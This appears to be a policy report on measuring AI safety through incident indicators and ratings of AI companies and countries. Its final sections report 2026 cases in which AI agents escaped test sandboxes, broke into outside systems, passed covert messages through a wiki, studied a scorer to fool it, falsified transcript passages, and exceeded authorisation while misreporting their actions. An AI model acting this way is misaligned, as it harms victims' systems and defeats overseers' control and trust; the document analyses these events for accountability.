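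Another useful measure is the share of serious incidents that the developer found before any outsider did. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of incidents. A rising share of incidents found first by the developer would suggest that monitoring is improving. The share would also rise if outsiders stopped looking or if the developer padded the list with minor problems it found itself. The measure should cover only serious incidents to limit such padding. No official channel publishes the data needed to calculate it.

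The number of near misses per harmful incident is harder to interpret. In the English hospital data, 70.3% of reports involved no harm and 0.9% involved severe harm or death, a ratio of about 78 to 1. If an AI developer reported 10 harms and 10 near misses, one could reasonably suspect it of ignoring most of its warnings. But a rise from 10 near misses to 200 could mean that staff had become more open or that the system had become more dangerous. Flooding also raises the ratio. The ratio may be good enough to identify companies that report suspiciously few near misses, but it shouldn't be a target.

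Published corrective action comes closest to measuring risk reduction. The measure would be the share of serious incidents for which the developer has published the cause and the fix within, say, 90 days, and an outside body has confirmed that the fix works. Without that confirmation, a company could satisfy the measure with a reassuring statement. Regulators could also track the share of incidents that repeat a fault the developer had declared fixed, since a repeat is evidence that the fix failed. Outsiders can already calculate some of this from developers' incident reports, but only for incidents that a company has disclosed or someone else has exposed.

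## Ratings that separate pledges, policies and actions

Checking whether a developer has fixed a fault it declared fixed means comparing what the company promised with what it did. Climate researchers have made this comparison for governments since 2009. Climate Action Tracker, a project of the institutes Climate Analytics and NewClimate Institute, rates each country's emissions targets separately from its policies and action. It also projects how much the world will warm by 2100 if governments keep none, some or all of their promises.

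| What governments do | Projection in November 2021 | Projection in November 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Only continue their current policies | 2.7°C | 2.7°C |
| Also meet their targets for 2030 | 2.4°C | 2.6°C |
| Also meet their binding long-term targets | 2.1°C | 2.1°C |
| Also meet every net-zero target they have announced | 1.8°C | 1.9°C |

By November 2021, more than 140 governments had announced or were considering a net-zero target, so a count of pledges would have looked excellent. But projected warming under current policies did not fall over the next three years. In 2024 it was still 0.8°C higher than it would be if governments kept every promise.

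A gap like this can also narrow without any improvement in policies. The difference between projected warming under current policies and under the 2030 targets shrank from 0.3°C to 0.1°C only because projected warming under the targets rose. A government can also close its own gap by adopting a target that it would reach anyway. Readers therefore need separate ratings of the target and the policies as well as the gap between them.

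AI safety has no unit of measurement comparable to a tonne of greenhouse gas, so raters of AI companies and governments have to use checklists or expert judgement.

### Three ratings of AI companies and countries

In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined the following year. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using excerpts from the original wording. They searched for anything the 16 companies had published about their own conduct by the end of 2024. Two of them independently scored every company on every indicator, and the whole team settled disagreements.

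The companies met 53% of the indicators on average, ranging from 83% for OpenAI to 13% for Apple. The average for the commitment on third-party reporting was 34%. Its two indicators were whether a company offered bounties or prizes to outsiders who found flaws in its AI systems, and whether its existing bug bounty programme covered them. Half of the companies met neither. This is one of the more reliable low scores in the study, because a bounty works only if people know about it, so companies have little reason to hide one.

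The highest average was 92%, for marking AI-generated sound and images, but it was inflated because half of the companies received the points despite making no models that produce either. Among the eight that made such models, the average was 84%.

Security of model weights had the lowest average, which the study reports as 17% in its summary and 22.9% in its results. The details show that 17% is right. Eleven companies met none of the three indicators, and the three best (OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft) met two each. Even if the other two companies had also met two each, the average would be 21%.

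The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers a much wider range of conduct. The institute's staff collected evidence on nine companies until 3 June 2026, organised it under 37 indicators in six domains, and sent it to seven outside experts. The experts gave each company a letter grade for each domain they reviewed, with an A worth 4.0 and an F worth zero. They could weigh the indicators within a domain as they liked. The institute averaged the experts' grades for each domain, then averaged the six domain scores to get an overall score. The next table shows the overall results, the grades in three domains, and which companies answered the institute's survey.

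| Company | Overall | Safety frameworks | Risk assessment | Current harms | Answered survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 (C+) | B- | C+ | B- | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 (C) | C+ | C+ | C | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 (C) | C | C+ | C | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 (D+) | C- | D+ | D- | Yes |
| Z.ai | 0.88 (D-) | D- | F | C- | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 (D-) | D- | F | C- | No |
| xAI | 0.65 (F) | D | D- | F | No |
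| DeepSeek | 0.47 (F) | F | F | D- | No |
| Mistral | 0.33 (F) | F | F | F | No |

A third rating, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), assesses governments. The World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, published it in November. The rating places 24 countries in one of five tiers (S, A, B, C and D) on each of 22 indicators. The tiers depend on 130 yes-or-no facts, such as whether a country has a law on AI-generated content. In principle, adopting a rule does not count as implementing it, because indicators of implementation require a record of enforcement, an emergency exercise or a similar act since January 2024.

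Tiers S and A count as "relatively stable arrangements". Countries reached these tiers in 51% of the assessments for institutions and organisation, but in only 36% for verification and compliance. Only 6 of the 24 countries had stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

### How one meeting can lift a country a tier

The World Internet Conference publishes its rules for every tier, so outsiders can test them. In the category for laws, policies and ethical rules, a country reaches tier B if it has at least one of six kinds of AI law or rule. It reaches tier A if a regulator has also penalised or investigated a specific AI product, or held a single regulatory meeting about one.

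A country can also meet the requirement for a law without having a binding one, because one of the six kinds includes bills submitted to the legislature and laws in force that impose no obligations. A country could therefore reach tier A with a bill that never passes and one meeting with a chatbot company. The meeting doesn't have to concern the bill, because action by data-protection, consumer and competition authorities counts.

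Other categories are much stricter. For incident reporting, tier A requires an official channel, a legal duty to report, and a published record of officials receiving or handling a specific incident. A country with the channel and the legal duty but no such record stays in tier B.

These differences affect the comparison between 51% and 36%. The 51% for institutions is 49 of 96 assessments across four indicators. Sixteen of the 49 come from the technical standards indicator, where a country can reach tier A by publishing standards, joining an international standards committee and having a work plan. Without that indicator, the share falls to 33 of 72, or 46%. Part of the apparent lag in verification is therefore due to harder tests.

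The principle that a rule is not an action also has exceptions within verification. A country can reach tier A for independent verification with a voluntary certification scheme and a rule requiring periodic reassessment, even if nobody has yet verified anything. It can reach tier A for transparency with a labelling law, official guidance and one domestic company that has signed a safety commitment, so a company's pledge can help raise a government's rating for verification.

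### Coding the 37 company indicators

The Future of Life Institute groups its indicators by subject. The next table regroups them by kind of evidence, based on the institute's descriptions. An indicator counts as a pledge if a company can satisfy it with a statement or signature, as a policy if it requires a written rule or formal structure, and as an action if it requires a documented act or a test result.

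| Domain | Pledges | Policies | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Current harms | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Safety frameworks | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Existential safety | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Governance and accountability | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Information sharing | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| **Total** | **5** | **9** | **23** |

Some of these classifications are debatable. The indicator for serious incidents covers commitments, frameworks and track records, but the table lists all of it as a policy. Four of the actions are scores on safety benchmarks, which result from a model's training and are not acts in the ordinary sense. Without them, there would be 19 actions instead of 23.

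Actions make up 62% of the indicators and policies 24%. But each domain has the same weight in the overall score, however many indicators it has. If the reviewers weight the indicators within a domain equally, actions account for 57% of the score, policies for 33% and pledges for 11%. Each of the four indicators for safety frameworks then counts more than twice as much as each of the nine for current harms.

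Mixing rules with conduct in one score has little effect on the ranking. The companies finish in almost the same order when ranked only on the two domains that consist entirely of actions. The mix matters more for individual companies, because it partly hides gaps between their rules and their conduct. Meta has a C- for its safety framework but a D+ and a D- in the action domains, and xAI has a D for its framework but a D- and an F. The reviewers criticised xAI because its procedures don't link crossing a risk threshold to a decision about release.

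Even the indicators coded as actions mostly record what companies report about themselves. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't verify individual claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. Readers also learn little from an entry for outside testing unless they know how much access the testers had.

Separating pledges, policies and actions helps most when they concern the same subject, as targets and policies do for emissions. The clearest example in the index is whistleblowing, where two indicators cover a company's policy and a third covers how it has treated employees who raised concerns. Reviewers found that the record did not match the policy at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba. Meta's written policy was of reasonable quality, but the company had enforced an agreement that stopped a person from criticising it. The index has no equivalent pair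 of indicators for pausing development, though several companies had made promises about it.

### A withdrawn promise

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for managing severe risks, once committed the company to pausing development unilaterally if it could not make its models safe enough. Anthropic removed that commitment in February 2026. According to the reviewers, under the new version Anthropic would only consider a pause, depending on what competitors do.

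Anthropic's overall score barely changed, so a reader who followed only the score would not know that the promise had gone. The July 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) gave the company 2.64, and the July 2026 edition gave it 2.66. Both editions, and the edition between them, gave it a C+. Small differences between editions mean little, because the institute has added indicators and a new reviewer joined the panel.

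In the written comments, one reviewer judged that Anthropic's retreat "has undermined safety frameworks across the board", and the institute's first recommendation to the company was to reverse it. Anthropic's grade for safety frameworks was still a B-, the highest of the nine. Reviewers also praised the framework's detail and its provision for outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, so improvements may have offset the lost promise.

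The scoring method limits how much the withdrawal could have lowered the overall score. With equal weights, each of the four indicators for safety frameworks makes up 1/24 of that score. If reviewers had lowered one of them from an A to an F over the withdrawal, the overall score would have fallen by 0.17, to 2.49, which is still a C+.

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause, and they hold the top four places. Mistral and DeepSeek, which have no published framework to weaken, are at the bottom. A rating that only deducted points for broken promises would favour companies that had never made any.

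Neither of the other two ratings could have reflected the withdrawal. The White House commitments did not include a pause, and the study's evidence ends in 2024. The national tiers require only one safety commitment from any domestic company, so the United States' rating would not fall when a single company withdrew one of its promises.

Some scoring methods would even reward withdrawal. Suppose a company has made ten promises and kept six.

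| Method | Promises counted | Kept | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any withdrawal | 10 | 6 | 60% |
| After it withdraws three unkept promises | 7 | 6 | 86% |
| The same, but withdrawn promises still count | 10 | 6 | 60% |

Wang and colleagues avoid this problem by scoring every company against a fixed list from 2023. An index that follows current policies could keep each withdrawn promise in the calculation for several years, with the date and the company's reason beside it. The reason matters because a promise can turn out to be unwise. A company might argue, for example, that pausing alone would let less careful competitors take the lead. Readers can judge that argument only if the rating shows that the company made the promise.

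### Raters who disagree

Environmental, social and governance (ESG) ratings of companies show how much careful raters can differ. Florian Berg, Julian Kölbel and Roberto Rigobon compared six major ESG raters in *Aggregate Confusion* (2022). The correlation between pairs ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54, whereas credit ratings from different agencies correlate at more than 0.9.

Berg and his co-authors sorted hundreds of indicators into common categories to find the sources of the raters' disagreement. They attributed 56% of it to measurement, meaning that raters scored the same attribute differently. Another 38% came from scope, because raters included different attributes, and only 6% came from weights. A rater who thought well of a company in one category also tended to score it higher in others. For an AI index, defining more exactly what each indicator measures would therefore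 probably improve agreement more than adjusting the weights.

Exact definitions were difficult even in the White House study, which used only yes-or-no questions. Its two scorers initially agreed on 363 of 480 judgements, or 75.6%. Two people who each answered yes at random 53% of the time would agree on about half, so the scorers achieved only about half of the agreement possible beyond chance. Wang and colleagues attribute the disagreement partly to vague commitments, such as a promise to empower "trust and safety teams". They published every score with its justification, so readers who disagree with a score can recalculate the result.

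The Future of Life Institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't measure how much its reviewers disagreed. Its published text suggests that they sometimes applied different standards. Several companies had reversed earlier bans on military uses of their models, but reviewers explicitly weighed military work only for Anthropic. When assessing governance at the lowest-rated companies, some reviewers found little to evaluate, while others noted that nobody had reported retaliation against whistleblowers there.

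Small disagreements between reviewers can change a letter grade. OpenAI fell from a C+ in the previous edition to a C with a score of 2.28, just below the 2.3 that a C+ requires. The institute reports the grade as a C+ in one place and a C in another. Assuming five reviewers graded each domain, OpenAI would have kept its C+ if two of them had each raised one grade by a single step. World Bank staff exploited similarly narrow margins in the Doing Business ranking. The institute could publish the spread of grades in each domain, without revealing who gave them, so that readers know which differences to ignore.

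The two company ratings also set different standards. They rank OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta in the same order, except that OpenAI and Anthropic swap places at the top. But OpenAI gets 83% in the White House study and a C from the institute, because Wang and colleagues checked whether a company had taken some step towards each promise, while the institute's experts judged whether its conduct was adequate. Wang and colleagues gave Meta the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some child sexual exploitation.

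### When silence counts as failure

In the White House study, a zero can mean that a company broke a promise or that nobody found a document showing that it kept the promise. Most of the commitments did not require companies to publish anything. This affects the scores for security of model weights most, since a company may have good reasons not to describe how it watches for disloyal employees. The eleven companies that scored zero there may still have protected their models.

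Adding "unknown" as a third answer would make this visible. Suppose the evidence shows that a company meets 15 of 30 indicators and fails 5, and the company discloses nothing about the other 10. Under the study's method it scores 50%, but its true score could be between 50% and 83%. Publishing the range would show readers how much of a low score is due to nondisclosure.

A rating that measures disclosure can fairly count silence as failure. The *Mistral Transparency Report*, from the research centre Stanford CRFM, gives Mistral zero on a question about how it collects training data from the web, because the company provided no information. That zero is accurate as a measure of transparency, but in a safety rating it would be a guess about what the company does in private.

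The Future of Life Institute tries to fill such gaps with a survey. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) names Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral as the four companies that did not respond. The five that did have an average score of 1.83, compared with 0.58 for the other four. Companies with better practices may be more willing to describe them. Answering also raises a company's score directly, because participation is one of the ten indicators for information sharing, and indirectly, because the answers serve as evidence for other indicators. For example, Meta and Google DeepMind got credit for whistleblowing rules they had described in the survey or only partly published.

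The direct effect of answering the survey could be enough to decide a grade. xAI, which had responded in earlier editions but not in this one, scored 0.65, just short of the 0.7 needed for a D-. With equal weights, full marks for responding would have added as much as 0.07, enough for a D-. xAI may still have deserved to fail, as reviewers also criticised it over sexual images that its chatbot Grok had generated, including images of minors. But whether a company answers a survey should not determine whether it fails on safety. The institute could publish a second score that leaves out both the participation indicator and the survey evidence.

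### Mistral and open models

Mistral, a French company that publishes the weights of many of its models, came last in its first appearance in the index. Mistral told the news agency AFP that the framework does not suit its approach to developing models, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic tops 2026 AI Safety Index*. Releasing open models seems to be the part of that approach that the framework fits least well.

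The objection is reasonable for some indicators. One is whether a developer prevents customers from removing a model's safeguards through further training, but a developer can't prevent this once anyone can download the model. Another is whether the developer discloses the standing instructions given to its deployed models, but other companies often write these for open models. The index also gives credit for outside testing before release. Outsiders can examine an open model in far more depth than a closed one, but mostly after its release.

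These indicators can't explain Mistral's overall result. Raising its grade for current harms from zero to a C would raise its score by at most 0.33, to 0.66, which is still an F. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud also publish the weights of many models, and both got a C- for current harms. Most of Mistral's other low grades concern things an open developer can do as easily as a closed one, such as publishing a safety framework, adopting a whistleblowing policy or testing for dangerous capabilities before release.

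Whether the index should make allowance for openness depends on its purpose. If it measures effort, it should not mark a company down for failing to do something impossible. If it measures risk, the lower mark may be right, because a developer can't recall an open model after someone discovers a dangerous use for it. The index could distinguish careful open developers from careless ones by scoring the decision to publish the weights separately, based on what the developer tested beforehand.

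### The interests of the raters

The Future of Life Institute campaigns on the risks that its index measures. One of the 37 indicators is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. Another is whether the company answered the institute's own survey. Neither is a safety practice in itself. With equal weights, the two make up about 3% of the overall score, so leaving them out would have little effect on it and would remove an easy objection.

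Another indicator covers companies' positions on AI safety laws, and the panel includes the president of Encode, a group that campaigns for AI regulation. Her experience makes her well informed about how companies lobby, but a company may reasonably see her as an opponent on that question. The institute says it chose reviewers without conflicts of interest, though it could also publish a declaration of interests for each reviewer.

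Some contributors to the national tiers have a stake in the results too. Staff at organisations including Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei, MiniMax and Tencent contributed content or comments to the World Internet Conference report, which assesses the government that regulates them. A finding that favoured China would therefore deserve extra scrutiny. The researchers published no total score or ranking of countries, so any bias would matter less.

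The two projects also share people. Yi Zeng, a professor at Renmin University of China, co-led the national assessment and sits on the panel that graded the companies. SaferAI, a nonprofit, developed the indicators for company safety frameworks, and two of its staff contributed to the national assessment. Nothing suggests that the overlap affected a result, and few people have the necessary expertise. But it makes the projects' shared findings, such as that independent verification is weak, less convincing than if they came from projects with no people in common.

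### Policies written to earn points

The easiest way for a company to improve its rating is to write documents. The Future of Life Institute's website lists ways companies can raise their future scores "with relatively modest effort". Much of the advice is sensible, such as publishing a whistleblowing policy, but it also shows companies which documents would earn points.

DeepSeek has no published safety framework and an overall score of 0.47. If it published a framework that earned the same C+ as OpenAI's, its overall score would rise to at least 0.73, a D-, even if it did no more testing. Its employees and customers would benefit somewhat if the company then followed the framework, but the score would rise before anyone could know whether it did.

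Five of the nine companies have published and updated frameworks, and the institute notes that they did so as American and European deadlines approached. A better grade for frameworks may therefore partly reflect the new laws rather than a company's own concern about risk. California's SB 53 also makes published frameworks binding on large developers, which gives them a reason to promise less.

A rater could give a policy full credit only after seeing a documented case of the company acting on it. A new policy could receive provisional credit for a year. Some policies apply only in rare emergencies, so a company might have no such case to show, and the rater would have to accept an exercise as evidence instead.

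Checking every promise in depth would be expensive, but checking a random sample can be enough to deter empty ones. Suppose a company claims to have kept 30 promises but has kept only 20. If an auditor picks five at random after the company has made its claims, the chance that the company kept all five is about 11%. But the company would have to open its records to the auditor, and none of the three ratings can require that.

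## The 2026 AI agent incidents as a test of the indicators

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic opened some of their records after their AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems. An agent is a model that works through a long task on a computer with little supervision. Three cases are dated well enough to test what the four indicators would have shown before and after each one.

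### Three timelines

In July OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. It ran them in an environment meant to keep them off the internet and switched off some safeguards to measure their full ability. Agents escaped this environment, and from 11 to 13 July they broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a research model that the company had not planned to release was mainly responsible.

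Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. Dubach recounts that it cut off the intruder on 13 July and published a notice three days later, without knowing who was responsible. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* adds that it had also reported the intrusion to law enforcement. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected. On 20 July, after an alert about agents inside OpenAI's own network, its staff first connected the two events. They told Hugging Face that day and the public the next day.

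Anthropic then searched its own records and reported on 30 July, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems at three organisations. Anthropic had run the tests with an outside partner, in an environment connected to the internet by mistake, according to Tolomia's *Anthropic's Claude AI models breached three real companies during cybersecurity tests* (2026). State of AI's *Anthropic Says Claude Models Breached Three Organizations During Cybersecurity Tests* (2026) dates the earliest intrusions to April and says that two of the three organisations had not noticed, whereas Good Morning America's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations on their own* (2026) says that none of them had noticed.

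In the third case, on 18 June, an OpenAI agent researching public medical spending got around restrictions on an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics and opened both public and non-public files, as Coker (2026) reports in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*. Mynavi News' *OpenAIのAIエージェント、オーストラリア政府の医療統計ポータルに不正アクセス* (2026) gives the fullest account of what followed. OpenAI learned of the incident on 11 August while reviewing earlier evaluations. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, met Australia's deputy prime minister on 1 September and did not mention the incident. On 10 September the company wrote to a public mailbox meant for security researchers.

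| | Hugging Face | Anthropic's earliest case | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | 11–13 July | April | 18 June |
| Developer discovers it | 20 July | 21–30 July | 11 August |
| Developer tells the victim | 20 July | Unclear | 10 September |
| First publication | 16 July, by Hugging Face | 30 July, by Anthropic | 23 September, by the prime minister |
| Event to discovery | 9 days | 82–120 days | 54 days |
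| Discovery to notice | Same day | Unclear | 30 days |
| Event to first publication | 5 days | 91–120 days | 97 days |

OpenAI learned of the Medicare event 54 days after it happened, and the notice to the government came 30 days later, for a total delay of 84 days. Under a 15-day deadline like California's, the notice would have been due on 26 August, six days before Altman's meeting.

The government also contributed to the delay. Dnews' *Για πρώτη φορά πράκτορας Τεχνητής Νοημοσύνης υποκλέπτει κυβερνητικά δεδομένα* reports that the agency running the portal took five days to tell Australia's cybersecurity authority about the intrusion. The portal's data were aggregate statistics, and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. But the government's systems had not detected the intrusion, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026)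 reports that an investigation will examine why.

### Choosing the date of discovery

20 July is the date most favourable to OpenAI in the Hugging Face case, but OpenAI's technical report on the incident lists several earlier signs. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring alert led responders to agents misbehaving in the same hacking test, and the staff on call advised that they did not need to stop it. On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of an internal service. OpenAI closed the gaps it had found and restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, but agents were back on the internet the next day.

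A 15-day deadline starting on 27 June would have expired on 12 July, in the middle of the attack on Hugging Face. Starting on 20 July, it would have expired on 4 August. OpenAI could defend the later start because in June its staff saw activity on its own network, not yet an attack on Hugging Face. But the June activity was a near miss, and a rule that covered near misses would have started the 15 days before anyone outside the company was harmed.

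Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these signs as missed opportunities. They are easier to interpret now than they were in June. OpenAI reports that the leaders who handled the 5 July incident did not understand the messages between agents. Judging the 27 June advice fairly would also require knowing how many similar alerts had turned out to be harmless, and OpenAI's account does not include that number.

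### METR's inquiry

In late July and August, two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research worked at OpenAI's offices to examine the attack. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from each other, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

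In explaining what the agents were trying to do, OpenAI gives most weight to their search for answers to the test, but Wijk and colleagues conclude in their inquiry that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. The difference matters for prevention because hiding the answers more carefully would do little to stop an agent that is studying the scorer. Without access to the agents' raw reasoning, outsiders would have had only OpenAI's interpretation.

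OpenAI limited the inquiry to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which left out the signs in May, and excluded its own investigation and planned fixes. It could redact any non-public information, though the researchers state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they say so. There was so much material that they had to leave much of the reading to AI tools they call often unreliable.

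METR took no fee, as usual, but it accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models. The researchers are unusually frank about the pressure on them. They say they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this "impacted judgment calls" during drafting and redaction. They stand by their conclusions, but their account is direct evidence that the need for future access can influence an evaluator, and paying evaluators centrally would not remove that influence.

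METR had wanted a broader investigation, which The Decoder reports would have included tracing misbehaviour to particular training runs and checking whether the developer's remedies would work. OpenAI analysed the training itself and found that agents had increasingly probed off-limits parts of their environment. No outsider has confirmed that analysis. Nathan Calvin of Encode, quoted by Mission Local, says the researchers did a good job but hardly addressed OpenAI's organisational failures.

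### What each indicator would have shown

| Question | Hugging Face | Anthropic's tests | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did a binding duty cover the model? | Publication probably, EU reporting no | Depends on which models were on sale | Probably as for Hugging Face |
| Had outsiders examined the model or the test environment? | None known | A partner helped run the tests, but no audit of the set-up is known | None known |
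| Did the event enter an official AI incident channel? | Not in California | None known | No, OpenAI used a general mailbox |
| Did a rating change? | Not in the July 2026 AI Safety Index | Not in the July 2026 AI Safety Index | Not in the July 2026 AI Safety Index |

A high share of compute under a publication duty would have been falsely reassuring. California's SB 53 probably covered the model behind the Hugging Face attack, because the law extends to internal use and OpenAI describes the model as comparable in scale to its frontier model GPT-5.6 Sol. But the law does not require anyone outside the company to check that a test environment is secure.

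The EU reporting share would have been more informative. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out that the AI Act's duties to report serious incidents apply only once a model is on the market. An indicator that counts in-house models as uncovered would have shown a gap in coverage where the attack began. Its value would not have changed afterwards, because the attack affected neither the law nor the amount of compute.

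The answer also depends partly on how the developer describes the model. In July OpenAI spoke of a "pre-release model", as quoted in KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. In August OpenAI called the model internal-only and said it had never intended a release. The agent in the Medicare case also ran on a research model, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026). If legal duties depend on whether a developer plans to release a model, the developer can change its legal position by changing that plan.

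A measure of outside access would have shown improvement after the attack. METR had examined top internal models at four companies in February and March, but OpenAI began the relevant training runs only in May and June, so even this recent and thorough examination was out of date. The inquiry into the attack was deep, but it would score zero on the indicator proposed earlier because it followed the event, concerned a model that OpenAI never planned to release, and gave the company a general right to redact. More evaluators gained access in the autumn. When access expands because of an accident, a rising share is weak evidence that risk has already fallen.

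Anthropic's case shows a different weakness. Its tests involved an outside partner, so a loose count of third-party involvement would have risen because of the same tests that went wrong. Someone has to examine the test environment as well as the model.

Official incident channels recorded very little. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, a deputy director of California's Office of Emergency Services said the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. The law counts loss of control only if someone is hurt, and according to KQED, it also excludes the kind of safety test OpenAI was running.

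That exclusion may not apply here, because it covers deception by a model in a test designed to provoke deception, and OpenAI was testing hacking. Sixteen days after the hearing, Wijk and colleagues reported that about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated contained small falsified passages. Those passages could arguably count as a model deceiving its developer, although the state would also have to find that the deception clearly increased catastrophic risk. A spokesperson for the office told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". California's attorney general has opened a separate investigation.

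The one confirmed report to an AI-specific channel concerns a fourth case, in which OpenAI's agents took over a disused German wiki and used it to pass messages. Outside researchers discovered this activity. The European Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed a report but would not say when, so outsiders cannot calculate the reporting delay.

Public databases have trouble even counting these events. The OECD monitor's entry *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), dated 1 September, combines all three intrusions. The monitor has a four-day limit on grouping articles, so the July coverage probably produced a separate entry. A database could count the Hugging Face attack as one incident or as 700 agents misbehaving. If it recorded that attack as one incident, Anthropic's cases as three and the Medicare case as one, the five would equal 1.4%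 of the AI Incident Database's total for 2025, so they would barely change an annual total.

The share of incidents that the developer found first is more informative. Including the wiki incident, there are six in total. OpenAI found the Medicare incident first, and Anthropic found two or three of its own first, depending on which news report is right. The share is therefore 50% to 67%, but six incidents are far too few to show a trend.

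Anthropic's first intrusions and OpenAI's first warning signs happened before the AI Safety Index stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, but the experts who rated the companies could not have known about them. Only a later edition could take them into account, and the effect might be small. If the experts lowered OpenAI's grade for risk assessment from C+ to D+, its overall score would fall from 2.28 to 2.11, which is still a C.

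### Disclosure and silence

In July, when only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed such failures, KQED warned that the silence of other developers proved nothing. Later disclosures showed that the warning was right. Mynavi News reports that on 18 September Google acknowledged that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems without permission during a safety test in May. Meta has also disclosed an incident. In August, a ranking of developers by fewest disclosed intrusions would have placed Google above OpenAI and Anthropic because Google had not yet disclosed its incident.

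The number of incidents a company finds also depends on how thoroughly it searches. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic found its three incidents by reviewing more than 141,000 test runs, or about one incident for every 47,000 runs. A company with the same incident rate that reviewed 10,000 runs would have about an 81% chance of finding none. A company that reports zero incidents should therefore say how many runs it checked and how it checked them.

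The three cases are not independent tests of the indicators. OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search, and OpenAI discovered the Medicare event while reviewing its own earlier evaluations. Much of what the public knows may go back to one alert security team at Hugging Face. The cases were also chosen because something had gone wrong. To test whether developers with more outside access have fewer incidents, researchers would need to compare them with similar developers with less access, using equally thorough searches at all of them.

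### The release that OpenAI shelved

In September OpenAI dropped plans for an October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model, a decision that may have reduced risk without any new law. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the decision followed internal tests, and that the model sometimes went beyond what users had authorised and did not always report accurately what it had done. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

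A count of laws would miss this decision, and of the four indicators, only a rating of actions could give OpenAI credit for it. The compute share would stay the same, and there would be no incident to report. The access share could rise slightly, but for the wrong reason. If three of ten planned releases met the indicator's conditions and the developer withdrew one of the other seven, the share would rise from 30% to 33% without any new examination.

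Outsiders can check whether OpenAI releases GPT-6.1 Astra, but they can check much less about why it held the model back. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* reports that the model did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, which OpenAI's account did not name. A developer might also hold back a model for commercial reasons and cite safety instead. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the UK AI Security Institute found the predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, more likely than earlier models to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations. This finding makes OpenAI's explanation more plausible but does not confirm the results for GPT-6.1. OpenAI could settle much of the doubt by letting an outside body repeat the two evaluations and publish the results.

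Shelving a release also protects people only from the public's use of a model. The Hugging Face attack came from a model that OpenAI had never planned to sell, so a rule about releases would not have stopped it. The time staff take to stop a misbehaving model is a better measure for risks inside the company. According to Mint, an agent got past its internet restrictions during training on 20 September, monitoring caught it after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later. In June, its staff had let the test continue after an alert. This looks like an improvement, but the two events differed in difficulty, and both sets of times come from OpenAI. An embedded evaluator could check the times against the alert logs and report the same interval for every later case.
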